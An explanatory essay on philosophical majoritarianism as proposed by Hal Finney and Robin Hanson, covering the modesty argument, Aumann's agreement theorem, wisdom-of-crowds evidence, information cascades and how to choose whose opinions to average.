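# Philosophical Majoritarianism: Hal Finney and Robin Hanson on Deferring to the Majority's Beliefs

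## What did Finney and Hanson propose, and how does it go beyond the modesty argument?

Philosophical majoritarianism is the doctrine that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgment, so a person should start from that average and depart from it only for very strong reasons. Hal Finney, a cryptographer and software developer who later received the first bitcoin transaction, stated it in March 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had started the blog in late November 2006, as he recalls in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (2018). Hanson welcomed Finney's doctrine but raised several difficulties for it, and a year later he published a similar rule.

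Philosophical majoritarianism is part of the debate about disagreement in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief. The debate is about how far people should change their minds when they learn that others disagree with them. Writers in this debate usually treat belief as a matter of degree. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is likely but far from certain. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself and about as good at judging the question.

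### Finney's default

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, Finney (2007) admitted that his judgments were flawed and that he doubted his ability even to perceive his own biases, let alone correct them. The second admission matters more, because someone who could see their own errors would simply fix them and would not need anyone else's opinion. Finney compared his response to a twelve-step programme, in which people admit a failing, admit that they are powerless to correct it, and turn to a higher power. For Finney, that power was the collective wisdom of the human race. The post went up on or about 20 March 2007, the date of a reader's reply, *Believing in the Majority* (2007).

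Finney recommended starting with the majority opinion and adopting a different view only for good and convincing reasons. Most people instead start with their own opinion and then check whether the majority has good reasons for holding another. Finney applied the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to departures from the majority view, so a person needs more than the sense that their own opinion is sound.

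Finney set a high standard for departing from the majority because the decision to depart is itself subject to bias. Overconfidence leads people to overrate the support for their own views, so they find "good reasons" for dissent more often than good reasons exist. He thought upbringing makes this worse, because children learn to think for themselves and not to follow the crowd, and deferring to the majority can feel like abdicating responsibility. Since all these pressures favor one's own opinion, he wanted a substantial preference for the majority to offset them.

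Philosophical majoritarianism allows dissent. Finney granted that majorities have been verifiably wrong, and that on any given issue some people would do better to keep their own opinion. But on his premises, a person is badly placed to tell whether they are one of those people. "Majoritarianism" ordinarily means the political view that the majority should rule over the minority, and Finney added "philosophical" to distinguish his view, which is about belief. Someone could accept it and still oppose majority rule.

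Finney uses "average opinion" and "majority opinion" interchangeably, though his definition uses the average. The two can differ. Suppose six people in ten have a credence of 0.55 in some claim and the other four have a credence of 0.05. Most of them think the claim is more likely true than false, but their average credence is only 0.35.

The argument so far also doesn't show that the average of everyone's opinions is less biased than one person's, since people may share the same bias. Finney tried to solve this problem by picturing human opinion as a bell curve whose peak lies some way off the truth, and his argument depends heavily on whether that picture is right.

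Finney also faced the objection that the doctrine refutes itself, because most people do not believe it. He replied first that people defer to the majority far more than they admit, especially on factual matters where their survival is at stake. If the instinct to follow the crowd were not so strong, he argued, nobody would need to drum individualism into children. He also replied that this may be one of the rare issues on which he could justifiably trust himself over the crowd. Overconfidence was the bias he feared most, and an overconfident person would hardly be drawn to a doctrine that tells him to give up his own judgment. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because it rules out only overconfidence and leaves every other source of error, including the pleasure of holding a surprising view.

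A majoritarian has two answers to every question, one based on their own evidence and reasoning and one reached after deferring to the majority. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) discussed Rolf Nelson's observation that there is no good term for the first. It can be called an "impression", with "belief" kept for what a person concludes all things considered. Finney thought the impression is arguably the more helpful of the two for other people to know, whether or not they are majoritarians. This makes sense, because if a thousand people each report only the average to one another, nobody learns anything.

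### Hanson's rule

Hanson first responded in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, where he offered praise and then asked fifteen questions, from how to average probabilities to whether babies count. He did not endorse majoritarianism there, but he did offer it some help against the charge that it refutes itself. Most people think they are better than average at finding the truth. They can still grant that an average person does better by adopting the average belief than by forming his own, which adds error. So if they consider Finney an average person, they may well agree that he should be a majoritarian, even though they decline to be majoritarians themselves.

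Hanson (2008) proposed his own rule in *Reject Random Beliefs*, published that March. He argued that a person who wants to believe the truth should accept the average belief on any topic, unless they have a good and better than average reason to think that the causes of their difference from the average are substantially better informed than average. He was responding to a study of some 30,000 twins in Virginia, which divided the variation in people's opinions on each of 28 political topics into a genetic part, a part due to family environment and a remainder.

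Hanson argued that people should discard the part of their deviation from the average belief that their genes caused, since nobody chose their genes for accuracy about politics. The exception is someone with good reason to think that their genes tend to produce better informed beliefs than other people's genes. The same goes for deviations caused by the family they happened to grow up in, or by anything else they cannot defend. Even if clever people do hold more accurate beliefs, someone who inherited their intelligence should still give up the genetic part of their difference from the average belief of *clever* people.

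For him, a good reason had to point to a feature that sets the person apart from others, with good grounds for thinking that people with that feature are more likely to be right. An intuitive feeling that one's own beliefs have better causes does not count if almost everyone has the same feeling. Specific arguments for the belief do not count either, because almost everyone has those too.

Finney asked for very strong reasons to depart from the majority but said little about what kind. Hanson asked for reasons based on the origin of the belief instead of the case for it. A person with a brilliant argument for an unusual view might satisfy Finney. To satisfy Hanson, they would also have to explain why their argument deserves more trust than the ones that seem brilliant to people on the other side. However, Hanson's rule comes in degrees, so a person can discard one cause of their deviation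 and keep the rest.

Hanson illustrated this with property taxes. In his example, someone's position is 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, meaning they think such taxes serve widely accepted values well, and the average position is 50. In the twin study, genes accounted for 41% of the variation on this topic. Hanson suggested that this person might move from 90 to 81.

The figure comes from variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This person stands 40 points from the mean, and 40 squared is 1600. Taking away 41% leaves 944, whose square root is about 31. In one line:

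50 + 40 × √0.59 ≈ 81

The calculation answers a different question from the one Hanson posed. If all genetic differences vanished, the spread of opinion in the whole population would indeed shrink by a factor of √0.59, to about 77% of what it was. But the person at 90 needs to know how many of their own 40 points they probably owe to their genes. Suppose that a person's deviation is simply the sum of a genetic part and a non-genetic part, that the two are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Then among people who stand 40 points above the average, the genetic part is on average 0.41 × 40, or about 16 points, and the rest is 0.59 × 40, or about 24. Take away the genetic part and the expected position is:

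50 + 40 × 0.59 ≈ 74

The method that suits an individual should give genetic and non-genetic parts that add up to the full deviation of 40 points. The 16 and the 24 add up to 40, but the square-root method gives 31 points for the non-genetic part and 26 for the genetic part, a total of 57.

On these assumptions, Hanson's rule requires a concession nearly twice as large as the one he suggested. Genes are only one cause, and a person who also has no better than average reason to trust their upbringing or later experience would go all the way to 50, where Finney would have had them start.

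In *Beware Heritable Beliefs*, Hanson had applied the same reasoning to a smaller study of 339 pairs of twins. Genetic differences explained 66% of the variance in one group of attitudes, which included views on abortion and euthanasia, and none of the variance in another, which included views on books, chess and capitalism. Under his rule, two people with equally unusual opinions may therefore have to defer to the majority to very different degrees.

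### The modesty argument and Aumann's theorem

Finney and Hanson came to majoritarianism from an older, narrower idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the blog, had named it the modesty argument in order to oppose it. LessWrong's *Modesty argument* states that when two or more rational agents have common knowledge of a disagreement about a simple matter of fact, each should adjust their probability estimate toward the other's until they agree. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. People usually create common knowledge by saying something aloud, face to face.

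The inspiration was Aumann's (1976) theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A person's priors are the probabilities they start with, and their posteriors are those probabilities updated on their evidence. Assuming a common prior means assuming that the two people would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information.

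Aaronson (2015) illustrates the idea with an example in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. A stranger is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, and Alice and Bob give each possibility a probability of 1/4. Alice then learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice's credence that the stranger is a woman is 1, while Bob's is still 1/2. Their disagreement is not irrational, since Bob does not yet know what Alice thinks. Once she tells him her credence, his rises to 1 as well, even if she doesn't explain how she knows.

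The general proof starts with the set of all situations consistent with what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Because Alice's estimate is common knowledge, she gives the same estimate in every one of those situations, whatever her private evidence. Her estimate must therefore equal the average of the estimated quantity over the whole set, weighted by the prior. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and because he and Alice share the same set and the same prior, their estimates must be equal.

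How much this matters for real disagreements depends on the assumptions. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, surveyed the work that followed and found that similar results hold under much looser conditions, for instance when the two people are confident but not certain of what they are mutually aware of. They thought the common prior was the assumption that made a big difference. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, showed that the two people must also have common knowledge of which prior they share and of how each of them revises beliefs, among other things, and that natural ways of weakening any of these conditions allow disagreement.

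Finney acknowledged the loophole in *Agreeing to Agree*, where he called common priors the most notable of the exceptions that people invoke when they dislike the result. He suspected that most real disagreements persist for a less respectable reason, which is that each party ranks their own knowledge above the other's. He later based majoritarianism on the same diagnosis.

He also saw that the theorem does not support the modesty argument as Yudkowsky first worded it, without the condition about common knowledge. His counterexample uses two coins. Someone flips them out of sight, then tells one person how the first coin landed and another person how the second landed. Each person estimates the probability that both coins show heads. If both do, each person knows of one head and reports 1/2. When they hear each other's estimates, each can infer that the other was also told heads, because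 someone told tails would have reported 0. Both then raise their estimates to 1.

Strictly speaking, these two never disagreed, so Finney added a variant in which everyone knows that the first coin lands heads 60% of the time. Now the person who saw the first coin reports 0.5, the person who saw the second reports 0.6, and again both move to 1. If they had averaged their estimates to get 0.55, they would have lost nearly all the information in the two reports. To update honestly, each person has to work out what evidence must lie behind the other's number, and the result can fall well outside the range of the two opinions.

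Yudkowsky fixed the wording by limiting the argument to disagreements that are already common knowledge. In the coin case, the disagreement disappears before it becomes common knowledge. Finney objected that ideal reasoners with a common prior can never have common knowledge of a disagreement, and Yudkowsky replied that this was why he had specified human beings. The modesty argument therefore applies only to people who have already broken at least one of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't show which condition was broken or who broke it.

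In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World* Finney described what happens to someone who follows the advice too literally. A person with no firm view meets a committed partisan, reasons that the partisan must have grounds for being committed so long, and adopts the same view. Then they meet a partisan of the other side and switch. They could have predicted both changes, but a rational person cannot expect new information to move their opinion in a known direction, since they should have moved it already. Finney concluded that the stubborn partisan does not meet Aumann's conditions, and that neither the theorem nor the modesty argument offers much guidance in a world full of disagreement, so people have to settle controversial issues on other grounds. His doctrine of March 2007 looks like an attempt to supply those grounds, though he did not present it that way.

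### From one peer to all of humanity

The modesty argument concerns two people, or a few, who have talked. Philosophical majoritarianism replaces the other person with the whole of humanity, which removes most of the argument's conditions. A majoritarian does not need conversation or common knowledge, only some idea of what people think, which a good opinion poll could provide. Most importantly, they do not need to regard the people they defer to as their equals. Majoritarianism also solves the wavering listener's problem, because the average already includes both partisans and does not depend on which of them the listener met last.

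Dropping equal competence is the boldest of these changes. By comparison, the equal weight view that Elga (2007) defended in *Reflection and Disagreement* concerns epistemic peers, and says that a person should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races, each regarding the other as equally good at it. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right every time they disagreed, that friend would end up very confident of being the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga thought this absurd, and his argument is hard to resist.

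Under the refined equal weight view, a person who learns that an adviser disagrees should be as confident of being right as they would have been before working through the question, had they considered a disagreement arising in those circumstances. This is different from averaging the two people's credences. Suppose someone has a friend who cannot think straight in hot weather, and would have been 80% confident that the friend would be the one in error if they disagreed on a hot day. If they then disagree on a hot day, that person should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong. Elga also accepted that when a lone dissenter faces 99 peers who have judged the question independently, the peers' judgments should far outweigh the dissenter's own assessment.

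That sounds close to Finney, but Elga allowed an exception that Finney mostly did not. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view lets her keep her opinion. On contested political and moral questions, nearly everyone can reject nearly all of their opponents as peers for the same reason. A majoritarian would answer that Ann's verdict on souls and rights is also a personal judgment, open to the same overconfidence, and that she should have started from the average opinion there too.

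Aumann's theorem therefore cannot support the doctrine. It requires common knowledge of opinions, which nobody has with billions of strangers, most of whom have never heard one's own view and so cannot have taken it into account. Even where its conditions hold, the theorem establishes only agreement, and two people who share a badly mistaken prior can agree and both be wrong. Finney's claim is about accuracy, so he needs the separate premise that the average of many people's opinions is usually closer to the truth than the opinion of the person who consults it.

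## Why would the average be more accurate than one's own judgment?

### Finney's bell curve

To support that premise, Finney drew the range of opinion on an issue in *Philosophical Majoritarianism* as a bell curve, with the truth a little to one side of the peak. He shaded the part representing people who would be more accurate if they kept their own opinion. The shaded area always covers less than half of the curve, so Finney concluded that on average people will improve their estimates by adopting the majority's.

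A formula makes the picture exact. Suppose opinions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average opinion misses the truth by b. A person beats the average if their own opinion lies less than b from the truth, on either side. These people occupy a stretch of the curve that begins at the average and ends 2b away from it, with the truth in the middle. Their share of the population is:

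Φ(2b/σ) − 1/2

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve below a given point. If the average is off by 2 and the standard deviation is 10, about 16% of people do better to keep their own view. If the average is off by 10, the share is 48%.

Finney also observed that the shaded area shrinks when opinions spread out more widely around the same average. More people then gain by giving up their views, but only because individuals have become less accurate while the average is just as accurate as before.

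Counting how many people are less accurate than the average also doesn't show how much they would gain by adopting it. Adopting the average cuts a person's typical error from about 8.1 to 2 in the first case, but only from about 11.7 to 10 in the second, which is hardly worth the trouble.

If "average" means the median, the claim that no more than half of people lose by deferring doesn't depend on the guesses following a bell curve. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the median is closer to the truth than every guess on its other side, and those make up half of all guesses. This would be true even if the guesses were random numbers.

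If "average" means the mean, the claim depends on errors being symmetric. Suppose nine people guess 100, one guesses 200, and the truth is 100. The mean is 110, so nine of the ten people become less accurate by adopting it. The average squared error still falls from 1,000 to 100, because the tenth person's error was so large, but the average distance from the truth stays at 10.

When people estimate quantities, their guesses are often lopsided. In the experiment reported in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, people's first guesses had a long upper tail and looked roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the guesses follow a bell curve. A statistical test found no significant departure from that shape for 84% of the 32 questions. If the truth lies at the median of such a distribution and the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, the mean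 overshoots the truth by 65%, and about 54% of people's own guesses are closer to the truth than the mean is.

### The error identity

Another argument for averaging makes no assumption about the shape of opinion. For any set of guesses:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

If three people guess 60, 80 and 130 when the truth is 100, their average guess is 90, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, which average about 967. The variance of the guesses around 90 is about 867, and 967 − 867 = 100. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance. Since variance is never negative, the average guess can't have a larger squared error than the guessers have on average, and it has a smaller one whenever any two of them disagree.

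This looks like a proof of majoritarianism. Someone who keeps their own estimate seems to need a reason for thinking they did better than average, and almost everyone thinks that about themselves. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Error of Crowds*, set out this argument in order to attack it. He objected first that the identity is a tautology, which would still hold if someone weighed a group of experts and treated their weights as estimates of the price of oil. That is correct, but it doesn't fully refute the argument, because an identity that holds for any numbers also holds for real opinions. However, the identity guarantees only that the average is more accurate than a typical member of the group, so the average of the experts' weights would still be a useless forecast.

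His second objection concerns the loss function, the rule that says how bad an error of a given size is. The identity works for squared error. Yudkowsky imagined a professor who tells the class that their answers to a problem all err in the same direction, and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of their error. Suppose the guesses are 60, 70 and 80 and the truth is 100. If every student switches to the average guess, 70, each loses √30, or about 5.48 marks. If they keep their own guesses, they lose √40, √30 and √20 marks, which is slightly less on average, about 5.42.

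Jensen's inequality explains the reversal. If a loss function is convex, so that each extra unit of error adds at least as much loss as the last, the loss from the average guess is no greater than the average loss. If it is concave, so that each extra unit adds less, the loss from the average guess is at least as great as the average loss. Square-root loss, which suits problems where a near miss is almost as bad as a wide one, is concave as long as everyone errs on the same side.

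Yet the students would surely be wise to discuss the problem, whatever the penalty. Yudkowsky inferred that the benefit of talking can't come from the identity. Either sharing thoughts differs from averaging opinions, or a person who sticks to an opinion differs from a randomly chosen member of the group.

Finney replied in the discussion that people usually measure error by its absolute size. On that measure, the error of the average guess is never larger than the average error of the individual guesses. The two are equal when everyone errs on the same side, as in the professor's class. The average guess has the smaller error when some guesses are too high and others too low, which the psychologists Richard Larrick and Jack Soll call bracketing.

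Hanson instead replied that a majoritarian should average people's probability distributions and then choose the answer that maximises expected utility under the combined distribution. With an unusual penalty, that answer may not be the mean. He also complained that the students had formed their estimates before they heard about the penalty and the shared error.

Yudkowsky granted that this rescued majoritarianism, but said it did not rescue the argument based on the identity. The natural way to score a probability is by its logarithm. The identity does not apply to logarithmic scores, but Jensen's inequality does, and here it favors averaging. If two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.3 in something that turns out to be true, their scores average −0.65, while their mean credence of 0.6 scores −0.51. If it turns out to be false, the mean credence again does better, scoring −0.92 against an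 average of −1.33.

Yudkowsky thought the central question was whether a person can legitimately regard themselves as better than a random member of the crowd. A simple model shows what being better would require. Suppose everyone in a large crowd shares an error of 10, and each also has an independent error of their own. Averaging removes the independent errors but leaves the shared one, so the crowd's squared error is about 100. A careful person who has the shared error and an independent error of only 2 has an expected squared error of 104, which is slightly worse than the crowd's. A sloppier person with an independent error of 8 but without the shared error would do better than the crowd, with an expected squared error of 64. Being more careful than other people therefore doesn't help a person beat a large crowd's average unless it frees them from the shared error.

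### Which average of probabilities?

Hanson's reply depends on knowing how to average probabilities, one of the questions he had put to Finney. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.5 in some claim and another has 0.01. Linear averaging adds the two and divides by two, which gives 0.255. Normalised geometric averaging multiplies the two credences that the claim is true and takes the square root, does the same for the credences that it is false, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

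√(0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.071  
√(0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.704  
0.071 / (0.071 + 0.704) ≈ 0.09

So "the average opinion" may be about one in four or about one in eleven, and nothing in Finney's doctrine selects between them.

Both methods have drawbacks. A geometric average is zero if anyone's credence is exactly zero, which is a serious defect in a method meant for billions of people. A linear average depends on whether people update on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose both people learn something ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they update first, their credences become about 0.91 and 0.09, and the linear average is 0.50. If they average first and then update, they get 0.77. The geometric average is 0.50 either way. Hanson specified people's most recent distributions, which amounts to updating first.

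### How accurate are real crowds?

The mathematics can't show how large the shared error is on actual questions. The most famous evidence comes from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Competitors, including butchers and farmers, paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. There were 787 usable entries. Galton published a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds.

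The standard deviation of the guesses was about 62 pounds, so by the error identity the entrants' average squared error was all variance, with no shared error. One entrant guessed the exact weight, so the crowd did not beat everyone in it, contrary to a common retelling. The entrants were also well suited to the task, since they were willing to pay to back their judgment of cattle.

Finney's favorite example was a class of 73 students who guessed how many beans were in a jar. Michael Mauboussin reported this result from his course at Columbia Business School in 2007. The jar held 1,116 beans and the average guess was 1,151, an error of about 3%. Individual guesses were off by about 700 beans on average, and only two students came closer than the class average.

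Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in *Useful Statistical Biases*, in which a class's guesses averaged 871 for a jar of 850 beans. He found it odd that people would make such large errors without tending to guess too high or too low, and wondered whether classes with less accurate averages had gone unreported. Some evidence supports his suspicion. In *Crowds* (2015), a teacher's blog post, a class guessed the number of M&Ms in a jar, and the mean was far off, mostly because of one student's guess. The Santa Fe Institute's *New Study Improves Crowd Wisdom Estimates* describes a study in which more than 800 volunteers guessed the number of gumballs in jars that held between 54 and over 27,000. A formula that corrected for bias beat both the mean and the median, which it could hardly have done if the errors had cancelled out.

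A better test needs many questions that nobody picked for their results. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, from the age of celebrities to the species of trees. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest. On a typical question, the crowd ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, which is modest because a median can't rank much below the 50th. But over a whole subject area of 20 questions, it ranked at about the 85th, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly and the crowd seldom did.

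The second figure supports Finney's argument better than the jar of beans does, since he proposed a policy for most issues rather than a way to win a single bet. However, the researchers left out questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one could be expected to answer, where a crowd helps least.

Research on advice supports another of Finney's premises, that people favor their own opinions too much. Soll and Larrick compared two strategies, averaging one's estimate with another person's and choosing the estimate that seems better. The better strategy depends on how much the two people differ in ability, how well they can tell who is better, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging can help even when the other person is less accurate. If the two people's errors are independent and unbiased, an equal average is more accurate than one's own estimate unless the other person's typical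 error is more than about 1.7 times as large as one's own.

People nevertheless average only some of the time when they could. According to *Seeking advice*, the most consistent finding in the field is that people give too little weight to other people's estimates. In an experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants tended to average when they combined two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when they revised their own, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy. Knowing their own reasons better than other people's did not adequately explain the difference.

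### What happens when people copy

Averaging removes only independent errors, and people who defer to one another no longer make independent errors. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over five rounds. Between rounds, some participants saw the average of the others' answers, and some saw every individual answer. According to Simoiu and colleagues, the range of answers narrowed but the collective error did not improve, and the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range.

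In Finney's picture, copying reduces the spread of opinions, σ, but leaves the average's error, b, unchanged. If the average misses by 2 and copying cuts the standard deviation from 10 to 2, the share of people who would do better to ignore the average rises from 16% to 48%. An outsider could easily mistake the crowd's greater agreement for a sign that it is right.

Social influence does not always make a crowd less accurate. In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, the crowd did worse when people saw its running answer before giving their own, but about as well as usual when they saw only the three most recent answers or the three most confident. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends both on how far influence is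 concentrated in a few people and on how the first estimates are distributed.

The extreme case is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and agreement grows without new evidence. Suppose people decide in turn whether a claim is true. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three and can see the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. If the first two people agree, the third person should join them even if the third clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. The first two clues are both wrong one time in nine, and then a thousand people agree on a falsehood on the basis of only two clues, even though none of them reasoned badly.

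Partial deference does the same harm, but less of it. *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (Lewis, 2017), which argues for deferring to others, gives an example in which Beatrice starts with a credence of 0.4, averages it with Adam's 0.8 and announces 0.6. Charlie, who also starts at 0.4, then averages his credence with both of theirs and gets 0.6. He would have got 0.53 if Beatrice had announced her original 0.4. Because half the weight in Beatrice's average is Adam's, Charlie has counted Adam one and a half times.

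A comment on *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing a fresh observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they defer to that average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. If everyone's guess is nine tenths the average and one tenth their own observation, the first person's observation still makes up about 66% of the average after 100 guesses, compared with 1% if nobody defers.

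Finney acknowledged this problem in a discussion on Overcoming Bias. He conceded that if everyone were a majoritarian, people would have to do things a little differently, perhaps by publishing what they would believe if they weren't following the crowd. He didn't think there were enough majoritarians yet for this to matter much. But that underrates the problem, because he had himself argued that most people already defer to the majority on many issues.

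His remedy requires people to keep their impressions separate from their beliefs, a distinction Rolf Nelson wanted to name. In *Wire Disagreement Dilemma*, Nelson (2007) imagined three people who must disarm a bomb by cutting either a red wire or a blue one. One has found an apparently airtight proof that they should cut the red wire. The other two report equally airtight proofs for the blue, and there may be no time to compare them. Nelson complained that majoritarianism does not specify exactly what to do here. He proposed calling the impression an "Experience" and the belief formed by deferring to others a "Hearing".

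Nelson raised the matter again on 12 April 2008, in a comment on Finney's *Conformity Questions*, which argued that someone should generally defer when eight other people report seeing something different. Finney took up Nelson's point the same day in "Naming Beliefs" and asked readers for a name. According to the EA Forum's *Independent Impression*, a history of the idea, Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" and several others seconded him. The following year Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people explicitly separate impressions from beliefs, with impressions limited to evidence a person has verified themselves.

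The conformity thread has a good example of the distinction. A reader cited an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. 75% of people who were alone reported it, but only 38% of groups of three did, because each person saw the others looking calm and took that as evidence that nothing was wrong. Someone replied that people could announce what they notice before they take the consensus into account. They could then say that the building seems to be on fire, even if they suspect that the others know better.

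If people report their impressions, Charlie no longer counts Adam one and a half times, and the thousandth person in the cascade can add up a thousand clues. Each of them can still defer when forming a belief. But impressions are hard to collect. Opinion polls record what people believe, so the average that a majoritarian can actually look up already contains an unknown amount of copying. Hanson also doubted that impressions and beliefs could be sharply distinguished. He asked which of the two a person has after just looking something up in an encyclopedia, or when vaguely remembering having done so long ago. Averaging impressions also doesn't remove errors that people share without copying one another, such as a mistake that a thousand people all learned at school.

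## Whose opinions should count, and what about experts?

### Hanson's fifteen questions

Anyone averaging people's opinions must decide whom to include and what each person thinks. Finney included the whole human race and said little more. Most of the fifteen questions in Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism* concern these two decisions, and the answers can turn a majority for a claim into a majority against it.

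Hanson asked whether to count only living people or also to infer what past and future people would think. Most people who ever lived died before anyone showed that germs cause disease, so giving them full weight would probably mean rejecting germ theory. In another discussion on the blog, someone proposed giving the dead less weight to the extent that they lacked relevant evidence, so belief in intelligent design would count for less if the believer lived before Darwin. Future people should in principle count for a lot, but they are no help in practice. Their opinions are useful only insofar as the truth will shape them, and predicting how it will do so requires first estimating the truth.

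Hanson also asked whether babies and people of very low intelligence should get equal weight, whether to weight opinions by education or IQ, why animals or robots shouldn't be included, and what to do about people who don't understand the question. Suppose 30% of people understand a question, and 90% of them answer yes. The other 70% misread it, and only 20% of them answer yes. Overall, 41% answer yes, so the majority answer is no even though nearly everyone who understood the question said yes.

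The average may also differ from the view of the obvious experts, or from the price in a thick speculative market, where many people bet large sums on the answer. Such a market weights opinions by the money behind them, so most of humanity has no influence on it.

Three of the questions are about what counts as an opinion. A man who says that lottery tickets are a waste of money may buy one every week, so a majoritarian has to decide whether to count what he says or what he does. Most people have never considered most specialised questions, so their "opinion" on them is only a guess about what they would say if asked. Their answers may also depend on the wording. For example, an operation that 90% of patients survive sounds safer than one that kills 10%.

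The remaining questions are how to combine opinions and whether to correct the result. Besides the choice between linear and geometric averaging, Hanson asked what to do if the average seems inconsistent, overconfident or self-serving, as when a majority thinks that majorities should enslave minorities. He also asked about trends. If support for a claim has risen from 30% to 45% and is likely to keep rising, most people reject the claim now but will probably come to accept it. Although these corrections sound sensible, a majoritarian who makes them has to judge when the crowd is wrong, which Finney doubted he could do well.

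### Counting only people who have looked

A reader of Hanson's post offered a test case. Suppose Finney has blue eyes. Most people have never seen him and would guess brown, the most common color. But Finney and his friends have seen that his eyes are blue, so it would be silly for them to believe they're brown because most people would guess that.

Averaging credences instead of counting votes doesn't help. If a million strangers have a credence of 0.1 that his eyes are blue and ten friends have a credence of 1, the average is about 0.10001. The strangers' uncertainty doesn't reduce their weight in the average.

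Hanson replied that this case surely falls under Finney's exception for strong reasons. The exception lets Finney keep his belief, but the average opinion is still a bad guide for a stranger who could have asked one of his friends. The reader suggested that people should instead agree with the majority of those who have analysed enough evidence to form an independent, well-informed opinion, which here means those who have seen Finney's eyes. The reader conceded that deciding whose expertise counts can be much harder on other questions.

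This repair brings back the personal judgment that majoritarianism was supposed to replace. Someone who can't see their own biases may pick experts who share them. A reader of Finney's original post made the same objection, arguing that people fall back on their own biases if they have no independent reasons for choosing one majority over another.

Another reader thought majoritarians should rely on one another, since anyone with the ability and humility to become one is above average. Yudkowsky summed this up as each sophisticated majoritarian trying to adopt the average opinion of all the others, and asked what was wrong with the picture. If everyone waits for everyone else's average, nobody supplies an opinion to average. The group could avoid this by averaging its members' impressions, but someone would still have to decide who belongs to the group.

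The same problem came up over creationism in the discussion of the modesty argument. Hanson said he usually has to go with the rough middle of expert opinion, which is against the creationists, but he called deciding who the right experts are a thorny issue. A reader asked whether he meant college graduates, people with science doctorates, members of elite scientific societies or Nobel laureates, and why he would stop short of the most elite group.

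The reader's own answer was to keep moving to a more select group, provided it is otherwise representative, until the extra random error of a smaller sample outweighs the better judgment of its members. If a group of n people share one error and each also has an independent error, then:

expected squared error of the group's average = (shared error)² + (typical individual error)² / n

With some invented figures, the best place to stop is in the middle:

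| Group | Members | Shared error | Individual error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 10,000 | 6 | 20 | 36.04 |
| Specialists | 100 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Laureates | 2 | 2 | 8 | 36 |

The rule is sound, but nobody can measure a group's shared error on a question without knowing the answer. At best, people can estimate it from similar settled questions. That does little to resolve the dispute with a creationist, who may consider scripture better evidence about the origin of species than fossils, and so will choose different experts.

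### Letting the crowd weigh its members

*Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), by the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner, gave Hanson a way to choose experts without leaving the choice to each individual. He called it meta-majoritarianism. Each person's opinion is weighted by how reliable the others judge that person to be, and the judgments of people with more weight count for more.

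In the simplest version, everyone divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including themselves. Suppose A gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. The consensus weights have to reproduce themselves when the members' own weights are applied to them:

w(A) = 0.8 × w(A) + 0.4 × w(B)  
w(A) + w(B) = 1

The solution gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3. If A has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and B has 0.3, their consensus is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

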